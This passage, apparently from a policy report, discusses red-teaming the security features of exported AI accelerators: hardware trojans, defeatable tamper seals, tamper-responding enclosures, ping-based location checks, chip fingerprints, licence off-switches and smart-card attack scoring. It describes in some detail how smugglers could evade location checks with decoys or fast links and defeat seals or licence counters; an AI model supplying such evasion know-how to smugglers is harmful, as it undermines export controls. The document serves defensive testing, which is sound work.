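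Examining a whole accelerator this way would take too long. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study, Puschner, Moos and colleagues needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of a chip. At that speed, one microscope would take over three years to photograph the H100's more than 800 square millimetres, and the H100's much smaller features would slow imaging further. Photographing five square millimetres around the security processors and key fuses would take about eight days at the study's speed, so testers need the vendor's layout files to locate those parts.

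A physical attack may destroy the chip, but that doesn't always matter to the attacker. A smuggler who extracted a key from a ruined chip could use the key in another device to answer location checks. A thief who wanted a model's weights would need the chip to survive, or at least to retain the weights until the thief had read them.

No chip can withstand unlimited laboratory work, so a pass has to state how much effort the attackers were allowed. The pilot budget allows 60 days of specialist time, so the claim being tested might be that the laboratory cannot extract a key from any of ten chips in that time. Even if the attack failed on all ten, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. The team should also report anything it learns that applies to other chips of the same model, such as their start-up code or a shared decryption key.

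### Tampering before delivery

The attacks described so far start with a sound chip, but someone at the factory could alter the design before manufacture, for instance by swapping a few logic cells, the standard building blocks of a chip. Such a change, called a hardware trojan, could disable a security check in an entire production run, and no firmware update could remove it.

Puschner and colleagues tested whether inspectors could find these changes by comparing photographs of finished chips with the design files. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry names by a nominal size in nanometres (nm). Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that making altered chips would have been expensive, so the red team altered the design files after the chips were made. The inspectors had the same task as they would have had with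 altered chips, because they still had to find where chip and design differed without knowing what or where the changes were.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
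| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The inspectors found 37 of 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. They blamed poor image quality for some of the errors, since a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. The number of false alarms was manageable at this scale, but at the same rate a block of ten million cells would produce about 2,450 for someone to check by eye.

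Better microscopes would not solve the whole problem, because some cells that do different jobs look the same from the back of the chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a method that missed none of the original changes, then looked for such pairs of cells. They found five in the 28 nm chip's cell library, one each in the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries, and none in the 65 nm library. Many of the most similar pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes on a signal and one that inverts it.

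To show the danger, the researchers designed a backdoor for a small open-source processor that made it treat every program as fully privileged. The backdoor required swapping two cells at 28 nm and three at 65 nm. They didn't manufacture either version, and electrical tests or more specialised imaging might have exposed the change. They propose identifying the look-alike cells in advance and keeping them out of sensitive designs, which they expect to have little effect on chip area or speed.

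The H100's manufacturing process is several generations beyond 28 nm, so these detection rates are probably optimistic for AI chips. The closest comparison is *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, which describes an exercise on 7 nm designs that had not yet been manufactured. Four teams totalling 23 designers tried to make their layouts resistant to trojans, while three attackers looked for ways to insert them. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

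A government could repeat the 2023 exercise cheaply, because it needs only a few real chips and altered copies of the design files. The red team should choose some look-alike cells as well as random ones, since a real saboteur would choose look-alikes. If the inspectors find all the detectable changes in the security block, and raise few enough false alarms to check, officials can give some weight to their report on the unaltered files. A change made at the factory normally affects every chip in a run, so imaging one or two would be enough. To check whether someone swapped chips in transit, inspectors need a random sample.

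### What seals can and can't do

Seals are the cheapest way to detect tampering after delivery. For many years the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, studied how easily an attacker could defeat them. The team counted a seal as defeated only if an attacker could open it and then reseal or replace it without the normal inspection detecting the tampering.

By 1996 the team had defeated all 94 of the seals it had tried. Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, report that the attacks took between three seconds and 125 minutes, with an average of 4.3 minutes, and cost $56 on average. Expensive seals were hardly better than cheap ones. Ten years later the total had reached 244 seals, some of them for nuclear uses. Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, gives these figures for the fastest attack on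 each:

| | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to defeat the seal | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of defeating another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

At the median speed, one practised person could defeat the seals on 10,000 servers in about 120 hours. A seal like this adds almost nothing to c in the cost formula.

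The evidence is less rigorous than the precise times suggest. Only 7% of the 393 attacks went through strict blind tests with real inspectors. For 64%, the team relied on its own experience or on persuading the seal's users with a briefing. The seals are also at least 20 years old, and none was designed for AI chips. Still, a government should assume that a seal on an AI server is easy to defeat until someone has tested it.

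About 60% of the attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures, mostly changes to how people installed and inspected the seal, and Johnston doesn't conclude that seals are useless. He thinks inspectors need to know the likely attacks and practise on seals that have already been defeated. In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005) argues that defeating a seal mostly means fooling people, so tests should cover the inspectors, their records and the supply of spare seals. He also says that a seal can't "pass" a vulnerability assessment, and that an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities is worthless. A government can still set a threshold for its own use, such as requiring inspectors to recognise at least half of the resealed servers.

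Johnston's team also proposed a better kind of seal, the "anti-evidence" seal. It starts with secret information showing that nobody has opened it, and erases that information at the first intrusion. An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the attacker time to hide it. With an anti-evidence seal, the attacker would instead have to recreate the erased information.

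### Enclosures that respond to tampering

Tamper-responding enclosures apply the same idea to electronics. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes one as part of flexHEG, a proposal to fit AI chips with an extra processor that checks how their owners use them. The enclosure has to stop the owner from disconnecting that processor.

A fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls would detect drilling or cutting by a change in its electrical properties. Other sensors would detect radiation, unusual temperatures, lasers and voltage disturbances, and a battery would keep them working when the power was off. Besides erasing its keys, the enclosure could disable the chip by discharging a capacitor into vital circuits, by permanently changing millions of switches in the silicon, or by igniting a small amount of heat-producing material on the chip.

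A design without a battery would derive its key from the physical properties of the mesh, so cutting the mesh would destroy the key. This design protects secrets well but is less reliable for disabling a chip. The chip would have to depend on firmware that only that key could decrypt, and one dishonest employee of the chipmaker could leak an unencrypted copy that worked on every chip.

Similar enclosures already protect small cryptographic processors. In April 2025, four products from IBM and Private Machines held the highest FIPS 140 rating for physical security. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM product. *Technical Options* still says that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is difficult to estimate. Measuring that cost would be the most useful thing a government red team could do here.

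The main objection is that an enclosure suitable for a small cryptographic processor would be impractical for an AI chip. Cooling is the hardest problem. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. A barrier that also enclosed the cooler would need openings for air or liquid, which an attacker could use. *Technical Options* suggests metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool, or a sealed liquid loop that passes its heat through the enclosure wall. Both seem plausible, but someone has to build and run them at 1,200 watts before a government relies on them. The sealed loop looks more promising because the newest AI servers already use liquid cooling.

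Repair is a serious problem for large enclosures. If 5% of GPUs fail each year, an enclosure with eight GPUs has a 34% chance of at least one failure within a year, and one with 72 has a 98% chance. The owner would have to leave failed chips in place, pay for spares from the start, or send the whole unit to an approved repair centre. An enclosure around a single GPU avoids most of this, since the owner could replace a failed unit without opening it. But it would have to fit each chip design more closely, and would leave the host processor and its memory open to interposers.

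The extra cost seems the weakest part of the objection. *Technical Options* guesses that developers might tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% normally, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong political support. For a $30,000 chip, 5% is $1,500. The enclosure would be worth that if it added $10,000 to the attacker's cost per chip, but not if someone could get through it in 43 seconds.

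False alarms could cost more than the enclosure itself. If 1% of enclosures wrongly destroyed their chips each year, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose about $3 million annually. At 0.1% the loss would be $300,000, but proving a rate that low would take about 3,000 chip-years of operation without a false alarm. Testers would have to speed up the process by exposing enclosures to heat, vibration, rough shipping, power cuts and failing batteries. False alarms would do much less damage if the enclosure only erased its keys, because the vendor could inspect the chip and issue new keys.

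Testers can do most of this work without destroying any GPUs. They can put a heater and a cheap security processor inside each enclosure, run the enclosure at full temperature, and try to reach the processor before it erases its key. If 30 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 10%. Testers can then run a few trials with real chips to check whether the disabling mechanism works and whether a skilled technician could get a disabled chip working again.

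## Testing location checks and limits on use

A copied identity key would damage export controls most by undermining location checks, because another device could answer for a chip that has left the country. The usual proposal for these checks is ping-based location verification, one of several methods that IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* introduced to policymakers in 2024. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the round trip.

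### What a fast reply proves

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes T milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

**d = 200 × T / 2 = 100 × T km**

A reply after 12 ms therefore puts the chip within 1,200 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, that rules out China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. It doesn't distinguish Malaysia from Indonesia, though an export official may not need to know that. Using several servers can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance calculated for each one.

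The formula gives only a maximum distance, because cables bend and routers delay traffic. A chip 500 km away may well take 12 ms to reply. The owner can also delay replies on purpose, which makes the chip look farther away. Making it look nearer is much harder, because if the owner uses a decoy computer in Singapore to forward the random number to the real chip in Shenzhen, the extra trip adds to the measured time.

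*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* nevertheless warns that an owner could shorten delays with dark fibre (spare cable that companies can lease) and other fast links. How much this helps the owner depends on how the system converts time into distance. Suppose the system treats a delay of about 12 ms as 600 km, because ordinary internet traffic takes that long to reach a chip at that distance. A chip on a direct cable could be 1,200 km away and show the same delay.

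Light travels at 200 km per millisecond in ordinary fibre, but radio signals, and light in newer hollow fibres, travel at nearly 300. A cautious system would use 300, which widens the 12 ms circle to a radius of 1,800 km. The Singapore server could still rule out Hainan, but by a small margin. A server in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about 0.9 ms.

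Signing also takes time, and in ordinary fibre a 10 ms signature adds 1,000 km to the circle's radius. Operators could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who found a way to make the chip sign faster would then gain 100 km for every millisecond saved. A better design would have the chip and server agree on a temporary session key beforehand, so that the chip can answer each ping almost instantly. Testers would then have to attack the session key as well. If it were in the host's memory, as the driver's keys are in Nvidia's protected mode, the owner might copy it to a decoy without opening the chip.

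The random numbers also have to be unpredictable. An owner who could guess next month's numbers could have the chip sign them all in advance, load the signatures onto a decoy and move the chip elsewhere.

### CSET's assessment

In September 2026 CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judged location methods by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It considered inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and geolocation based on satellites, network connections or pings. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria, and every other method fell short on security. GPS signals, for example, can be faked, and real ones often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the CSET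 results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

CSET prefers a centralised ping system, with physical inspections to follow up its leads. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. This result depends on assumptions about how often smugglers evade each method. Nobody has yet measured this for pings, but a red team could do so.

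CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary, says CSET's design needs between 39 and 500 landmark servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods* estimates that the firmware work would cost under $1 million, not including the yearly cost of the servers.

The chip could sign its replies in software, firmware or dedicated hardware. According to R Street's summary of CSET's comparison, software is the cheapest and least secure option, while hardware is the most secure but can't be added to chips already sold. CSET recommends firmware. Any test of the location check would therefore need to include the firmware tests described earlier, because an owner who can run unapproved firmware may be able to make the chip sign whatever replies a decoy needs.

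CSET also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even if the chip changes hands several times. A certified third party would run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. These servers need testing too, since someone who controls one can report a false time.

CSET researchers think the method's "significant shortcomings" have had too little attention. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing a Tech Times account of CSET's work, puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best. That is about 32 km, or a third of a millisecond of round-trip time, so the method can't reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. It also can't show who is using a chip, so it wouldn't detect a Chinese company renting time on a GPU in Malaysia. And a chip can't answer a ping while it is in transit, so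 the method can't track it between export and installation, when diversion may be easiest.

Nvidia already offers a related tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets data-centre operators check the identity and location of their GPUs and covers more than 100,000 of them. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, to use the tool, but it did not say when the requirement would start or what would happen to an operator that refused. Voltgrid News reports that the signed reports behind the tool work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not the H100. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said in his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that the tool helps detect smuggling, but he conceded that no company could stop smuggling alone.

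### Recognising a chip without its key

Tee and Happel want to avoid relying on a stored key. No two GPUs are physically identical, so some parts of one chip are slightly faster than the same parts of another. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter over many rounds, and records the order in which they reach it as the chip's fingerprint.

The owner could record a single fingerprint and replay it from a decoy, so the program takes a seed, a number that changes which threads race and how long each one waits. Before sale, the maker would run the program on every chip with many secret seeds and store the results. Later, a server would send the chip one unused seed and compare the result with the stored one.

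The researchers tested 24 rented H200 GPUs, with two seeds per chip and ten runs per seed, for a total of 480 runs. They stored eight runs per chip and seed as the reference record and tried to match the remaining runs to the right chip. They succeeded 98.8% of the time using one run, and 100% of the time using the better of two runs (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%).

These are good results for a first attempt, but picking the right chip out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of a million. All the runs came from the same 24 chips, so they provide little evidence of how often two chips might be nearly alike. The researchers have not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, ageing and changes in temperature.

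Timing may be the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation adds 29 ms of uncertainty, which corresponds to 2,900 km. An owner who overclocked the GPU to finish 1% early could hide the same distance. Sending a quick signed ping and a slow fingerprint separately wouldn't solve this, because a decoy with a copied key could answer the ping while the real chip supplied the fingerprint from abroad.

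Registration would also take time. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds, and at eight runs per seed the maker would have to run the program on each chip for about 1.7 hours before sale. Daily checks would raise that to nearly 12 hours. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful as a second check on identity during an inspection, when an official has the chip at hand and the timing doesn't matter. Tee and Happel call for repeated red-teaming, in which attackers try to run the program faster or predict a chip's answer without having the chip.

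### What testers should measure

A government could test a location check with a few dozen of its own chips in rented data-centre space. The table lists the main trials.

| Property | Trial | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Location error | Ping chips at 20 or more known sites, at busy and quiet times, over both ordinary and specially fast routes | How far the calculated limit exceeds the true distance, and any case where it falls short |
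| False alarms | Run the check for months at honest sites, including some with poor connections | Alarms per chip per year, grouped by site |
| Detection | Move chips without telling the system's operators, first openly and then with a team trying to hide the move | Share of moves detected in each case |
| Resistance of the keys | Try to copy the identity or session key, or to collect signed answers in advance | Cost per chip, including development |
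| Network failure | Cut the connection, block only the pings, or take landmark servers offline | What the responsible official learns, and how soon |

Overestimating the distance to a chip only makes the location check less precise. But if a chip is farther away than the calculated limit even once, the guarantee is false, and the testers should find out why before doing anything else.

Testers should examine missing replies as thoroughly as false ones. A smuggler can block the pings and blame the network, and some legitimate data centres have no outside connection. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group that supports the Chip Security Act, points out that the bill allows on-site audits in such cases. Chips also stop replying when they break. *Near-Term Verification Methods* cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, about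 4,500 chips in a fleet of a million would fail each year, and a smuggler could report stolen chips as among them. Testers should file a false report of this kind and see whether anyone asks for the broken chip.

The inspections that follow an alarm should be red-teamed too. *Near-Term Verification Methods* describes a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that the men had already shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A test team could mix a few such dummies into a room of real servers. Inspectors who only read labels would probably miss them, but inspectors who switched on randomly chosen machines and had each one sign a report would find them quickly.

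Experts disagree about inspections by post. *Near-Term Verification Methods* rates random return requests as highly effective. These require the owner to send a specified chip to a US embassy or similar office within 24 to 48 hours. CSET, however, found that mail-in inspections fell short on security. Testers could help settle this by starting with a chip in a neighbouring country and trying to meet the deadline. A flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, so a prompt delivery may not show where the chip had been kept.

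In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer describes a way to detect movement without measuring distances: servers constantly check whether the servers near them are still there. A thief would have to move the whole group together to avoid detection. The check might catch someone who removes a few chips from a large data centre, but the smuggler in the Malaysian case moved the entire installation.

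### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms if diversion is rare. Suppose a system monitors 1,000,000 chips, of which 1%, or 10,000, are in the wrong place. Detecting 80% of those gives 8,000 true alerts. If the system also wrongly flags 1% of the 990,000 chips in the right place, it produces 9,900 false alerts, so fewer than half of all alerts are true. The first row below shows this case, and the others change one assumption at a time.

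| Chips diverted | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 8,000 | 990 | 89% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 5% | 1% | 40,000 | 9,500 | 81% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. If smuggling continues on a similar scale, the overall share could be well above 1%. It would still be close to zero in many countries, so almost every alert there would be false.

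A false-alarm rate means little unless it states the period it covers. If the 1% applied to each daily check, the system would produce 9,900 false alerts a day, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau that would receive them as already extremely short of resources. Requiring two failed checks on different days would remove most false alarms caused by temporary congestion, but not those caused by a data centre's permanently indirect connection.

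Chips in one building share a connection, so they tend to trigger alarms at the same time. If a badly connected site with 5,000 chips fails the location check, it produces 5,000 alerts but requires only one visit, so officials should count sites as well as chips. This clustering also makes a low false-alarm rate hard to prove, because a trial of 3,000 chips in one hall is closer to a single observation than to 3,000 separate ones.

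The 80% detection rate is also an average over smugglers of very different skill. A check might catch every careless reseller but miss the one group that knows how to evade it, which could also be the group moving the most chips. Testers should report results for careless and skilled smugglers separately.

### What a mining limiter taught

Location checks do not address a large part of the problem. Ansari observes that export controls rely on being able to verify who uses a chip after sale and for what, and to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips, but the controls themselves provide no way to do either. Limits built into the chip might make this possible. Nvidia has already sold millions of chips with such a limit, though for reasons unrelated to national security.

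In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. Nvidia released a card that detected Ethereum mining and cut its own mining speed by about half, and later extended the limit to other cards under the name Lite Hash Rate. The company said the driver, the card's start-up firmware and the chip checked one another, which should have made the limit difficult to remove.

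Within weeks, Nvidia published a test version of its driver that lacked the limit. It withdrew the driver, but copies stayed in circulation. Mining software developers then recovered part of the lost speed on the newer cards, and all of it by the spring of 2022. That year, an extortion group broke into Nvidia's network and demanded that the company remove the limit. The limit lost its purpose in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using miners.

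The accidental driver release is the best argument for testing all code the vendor has ever signed, including development versions it never meant to publish. One such file can remove a limit on every card that accepts it, at almost no cost per chip.

The limiter had to detect mining from its pattern of work, so programmers could gradually recover speed by changing that pattern. A chip designed to detect the training of a large AI model would face the same problem, and its opponents would have more money. A pass or fail result would leave out much of what officials need to know, so testers should report how much of the forbidden performance they regained after one, three and six months. If the limit halves a chip's speed and a workaround restores it to 80% of the original, the owner needs only 25% more chips to match the original performance.

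Miners took about a year to defeat the limiter fully. That may have been long enough to cover a shortage of gaming cards. But an AI chip may stay useful for five years or more, and its owner can store it until somebody publishes a way around its limits.

### Licences and off-switches

A chip that stops replying to location checks keeps working until somebody investigates, whereas a chip that needs a licence stops by itself when the licence runs out. Its owner therefore has to keep getting new licences from the issuer. A licence might allow a certain period of use or a certain amount of computation. The chip could receive it as a file, without a live network connection, which would suit isolated data centres.

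*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of small licence-checking circuits in every chip. Each circuit creates its own random number and accepts only a licence signed for that number, so an old licence can't be reused. Because the circuits act independently, an attacker with a focused ion beam would have to disable a large share of them. Disabling 1,000 circuits at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. At eight working hours a day and the earlier planning figure of $5,000 a day for a hired laboratory, this would cost about $52,000, more than the assumed price of the chip.

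Repeating the circuit helps only against attacks that work on one copy at a time. All the copies have the same design, so a mistake in how they check signatures would let an attacker defeat all of them at once. They might also share a power supply, a source of randomness or a final wire that carries their decision. Testers should look for such shared parts before measuring how long it takes to disable a single circuit.

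A chip with no battery can't measure how long it was switched off, so a licence that expires on a set date depends on a clock the owner may control. A licence that expires after a set number of operations avoids this problem, provided the owner can't turn back the counter by restoring an old copy of the chip's memory, or stop it updating by cutting the power just beforehand. Testers can attempt both attacks with ordinary equipment.

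The body that issues licences also becomes a target. Attackers could steal its signing key and license every smuggled chip, or take its servers offline and stop lawfully owned chips. Even without an attack, if a million chips renewed their licences monthly and one renewal in 10,000 failed, 100 chips would wrongly stop each month, and one stopped chip can halt a job that runs across thousands. A grace period would prevent most of these stoppages, but every extra week would also let smugglers use chips without a licence for another week. Testers should cut off the issuer during a realistic workload and record how long the owner has to fix the problem before the chips stop.

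### Whether such features make chips less safe

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer wrote that the company's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and should never have them, because a hidden control that one party can use is a weakness that others may find. The company cited the Clipper chip as a warning. Days earlier, China's cyber regulator had questioned Nvidia about its H20 chip.

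The H20 episode partly supports both sides. It shows that talk of tracking can reduce trust in an American company abroad. But no law required Nvidia to add a location check to the H20, and the company denied having done so, so refusing to add one didn't protect it from the accusation.

R Street warns more specifically that ping checks would create two new targets for attack: the secure part of the chip, or enclave, which would gain a path to the outside world, and the network of landmark servers, which an attacker could flood with traffic or mislead by delaying messages. It concludes that the new path would defeat the purpose of the enclave.

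That conclusion goes too far. GPUs in protected mode already accept a random number from a distant verifier and return a signed report, and a ping needs little more. The warning is still partly right, because new firmware that reads outside messages can contain new mistakes. A team can test for them by sending the ping handler malformed messages, as with any other firmware, and by giving one tester full control of a landmark server. The team would be testing the claim that this tester can learn only a chip's approximate distance and can't change how the chip works.

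Supporters make a similar distinction. The Center for AI Safety replies that ping software would confirm a chip's rough region without revealing what models or data it was processing, and that companies already collect more intrusive information about each GPU, such as its power use and temperature. This is a fair answer to the charge of spying if the software does only what its designers describe. A firmware update could later add functions, including one that stops the chip, but the vendor could already misuse its signing key to do this, even without a location check.

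Whether the checks are feasible is also disputed. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that real-time tracking can't work at scale, and that a location means little without context. For example, a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The point about context is strong, and CSET accepts it for remote users. The claim about scale looks weaker now that Nvidia has a tool on 100,000 GPUs, though those belong to customers who had no reason to resist it.

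Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia privately said it could build the tracking also counts against the claim that the requirement is infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Foster recalls company representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this", but says they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation. Instead of relying on memories of those meetings, a government can ask Nvidia for a working version on a few dozen chips and give the red team six months with it before writing the rule.

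## Rating the attacks and judging a clean result

By the end of these tests, a red team may have a dozen working attacks, ranging from ones that need only a downloaded file to ones that take weeks in a laboratory. Officials therefore need a consistent way to compare them. Smart-card laboratories do this with attack-potential scores, which are higher for attacks that are harder to carry out.

### How laboratories score an attack

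European laboratories follow *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's download page, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), version 2 has applied since 16 December 2025.

Laboratories score each attack twice. The points for finding it ("identification") cover devising the attack, showing that it succeeds, and writing a script of step-by-step instructions. The points for repeating it ("exploitation") cover what somebody else would need to follow that script on another chip. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, notes that the general Common Criteria method doesn't separate the two. ENISA separates them because people who rely on smart cards need to know how easy an attack becomes once its script is on the internet.

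| Factor | Levels | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour / a day / a week / a month; over a month / four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3; 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6; 8 / 10 |
| Expertise | Layman / proficient / expert / experts in several fields | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public / restricted / sensitive / critical / critical+ | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 / not practical |
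| Chips needed | Under 10 / 30 / 100; over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2; 3 | 0 / 2 / 4; 6 |
| Equipment | None / standard / specialised / bespoke / several bespoke types | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Special test chips | Public or not needed / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | Not scored |

A proficient attacker can follow an existing procedure, while an expert can devise a new one. Information is rated restricted if a vendor shares it under a confidentiality agreement, and critical+ if only a few individuals know it. Equipment usually counts as standard up to €10,000, specialised up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. The special test chips run any code the laboratory chooses, or contain a secret it already knows.

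The laboratory adds the two scores. A total of 15 or less gets no rating, 16 to 20 is Basic, 21 to 24 is Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 is Moderate, and 31 or more is High. An attack that is impractical on any one factor also rates as High. At the top evaluation level, a smart-card chip fails if any working attack scores 30 or less.

Thiebeauld (2015) gives the example of extracting an encryption key from a secure chip by statistical analysis. Finding the attack scores 17 points because it takes an expert up to a month and requires critical design information and specialised equipment. Repeating it scores 9 because it takes a proficient attacker less than a day with the same class of equipment. The total is 26, so the chip would fail at the top level.

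These scores are partly a matter of judgement. Evaluators seldom spend more than three months attacking a product, and they often estimate the score for repeating an attack without carrying out the whole attack again. The vendor can challenge the evaluators' figures, and if the two can't agree, the certification body decides.

### Two invented attacks on an accelerator

In the first example, a group buys critical design files from a dishonest employee of the chipmaker. Specialists in software and in chip analysis spend three months studying the accelerator's start-up code, using a high-end ion beam and 20 chips. They find a flaw and write a file that makes any chip of that model run unapproved firmware. This is the firmware attack in the table.

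In the other example, the key attack, one expert uses public documents, two chips and ordinary side-channel equipment. After three weeks, the expert can recover a chip's identity key from its electromagnetic emissions. A trained technician can then do the same to any other chip of that model, but needs three days for each chip.

| Factor | Firmware attack: finding | Firmware attack: repeating | Key attack: finding | Key attack: repeating |
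|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months: 5 | Ten minutes: 0 | Three weeks: 3 | Three days: 4 |
| Expertise | Two fields: 7 | Layman: 0 | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Chips needed | 20: 1 | One: 0 | Two: 0 | One: 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke: 5 | Standard: 2 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Special test chips | None: 0 | Not scored | None: 0 | Not scored |
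| **Subtotal** | **24** | **2** | **11** | **10** |

The firmware attack scores 26 in total, rated Moderate, and the key attack scores 21, rated Enhanced-Basic. If a government set its pass mark at 25, the chip would fail because of the key attack but not the firmware attack. For export control, those results should be reversed, as some illustrative costs show.

| | Firmware attack | Key attack |
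|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $2 million | $150,000 |
| Cost of each chip, including breakage | $10 | $4,000 |
| Total for one chip | $2 million | $154,000 |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $2.1 million | $40.2 million |
| Work on 10,000 chips | About 1,700 hours, much less if automated | 30,000 working days |
| Can an update stop it on chips already sold? | No, because the start-up code is fixed in the silicon | Perhaps, by limiting how often the chip signs |

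The score ranks the attacks correctly for a thief who needs a single chip, since the key attack is far cheaper. Above about 460 chips, the firmware attack costs less. The score can't reflect this, because three days of work adds 4 points whether the attacker does it once or 10,000 times.

Even an attack that takes no effort to repeat can reach the High band. ENISA gives no repeating points when an attacker extracts a master key that every chip shares, because the script can include the key. But if finding that key took more than four months, experts in several fields, critical+ information, over 100 chips and several bespoke machines, the attack would score 6 + 7 + 9 + 3 + 7 = 32. The chip would pass at the top level even though anyone with the script could defeat every copy of it.

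The points for the number of chips an attack needs also suit smart cards better than accelerators. Nine smart cards cost very little, so it makes sense to give no points for needing them. An attack that needs nine accelerators also gets no points for them, although they cost $270,000 at $30,000 each. Needing a microscope at a similar price adds 5 points.

Other schemes don't rely on the total score alone. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (2022) set a minimum score for repeating an attack on a payment terminal, as well as a minimum total. Planting a bug in a PIN keypad had to score at least 26, with at least 13 for repeating the attack. Extracting the keys that protect PINs had to score at least 35, with at least 15 for repeating it. The PCI council has its own points table, so a chip programme can copy the principle but not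 the numbers. The programme should also consult the newer version 7.0, which changed 59 requirements, according to Malone's *Just Published* (2025).

The protection profile for secure enclaves goes further towards treating reusable attacks separately. Lavatelli explains that the profile assumes whoever finds a flaw may use any equipment and destroy several devices, then distribute malicious software that others only have to run.

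A report on an accelerator should therefore give separate scores for finding an attack and for repeating it, along with the measured cost per chip, the share of chips ruined, the number of chips with the same flaw and whether an update can fix it. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) suits tamper-responding enclosures better than the smart-card guidance does. It adds a factor for the attacker's window of opportunity, though a chip's owner can take as long as they like.

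### What 30 detections out of 30 can prove

When the testers have no working attack to score, officials have to judge how likely the team was to find a flaw if one existed. ENISA expects top-level testing of a new smart-card chip to take about three person-months. The pilot programme described earlier has 60 person-months of specialist time, but its chip is far larger, so officials can't judge that likelihood from hours alone.

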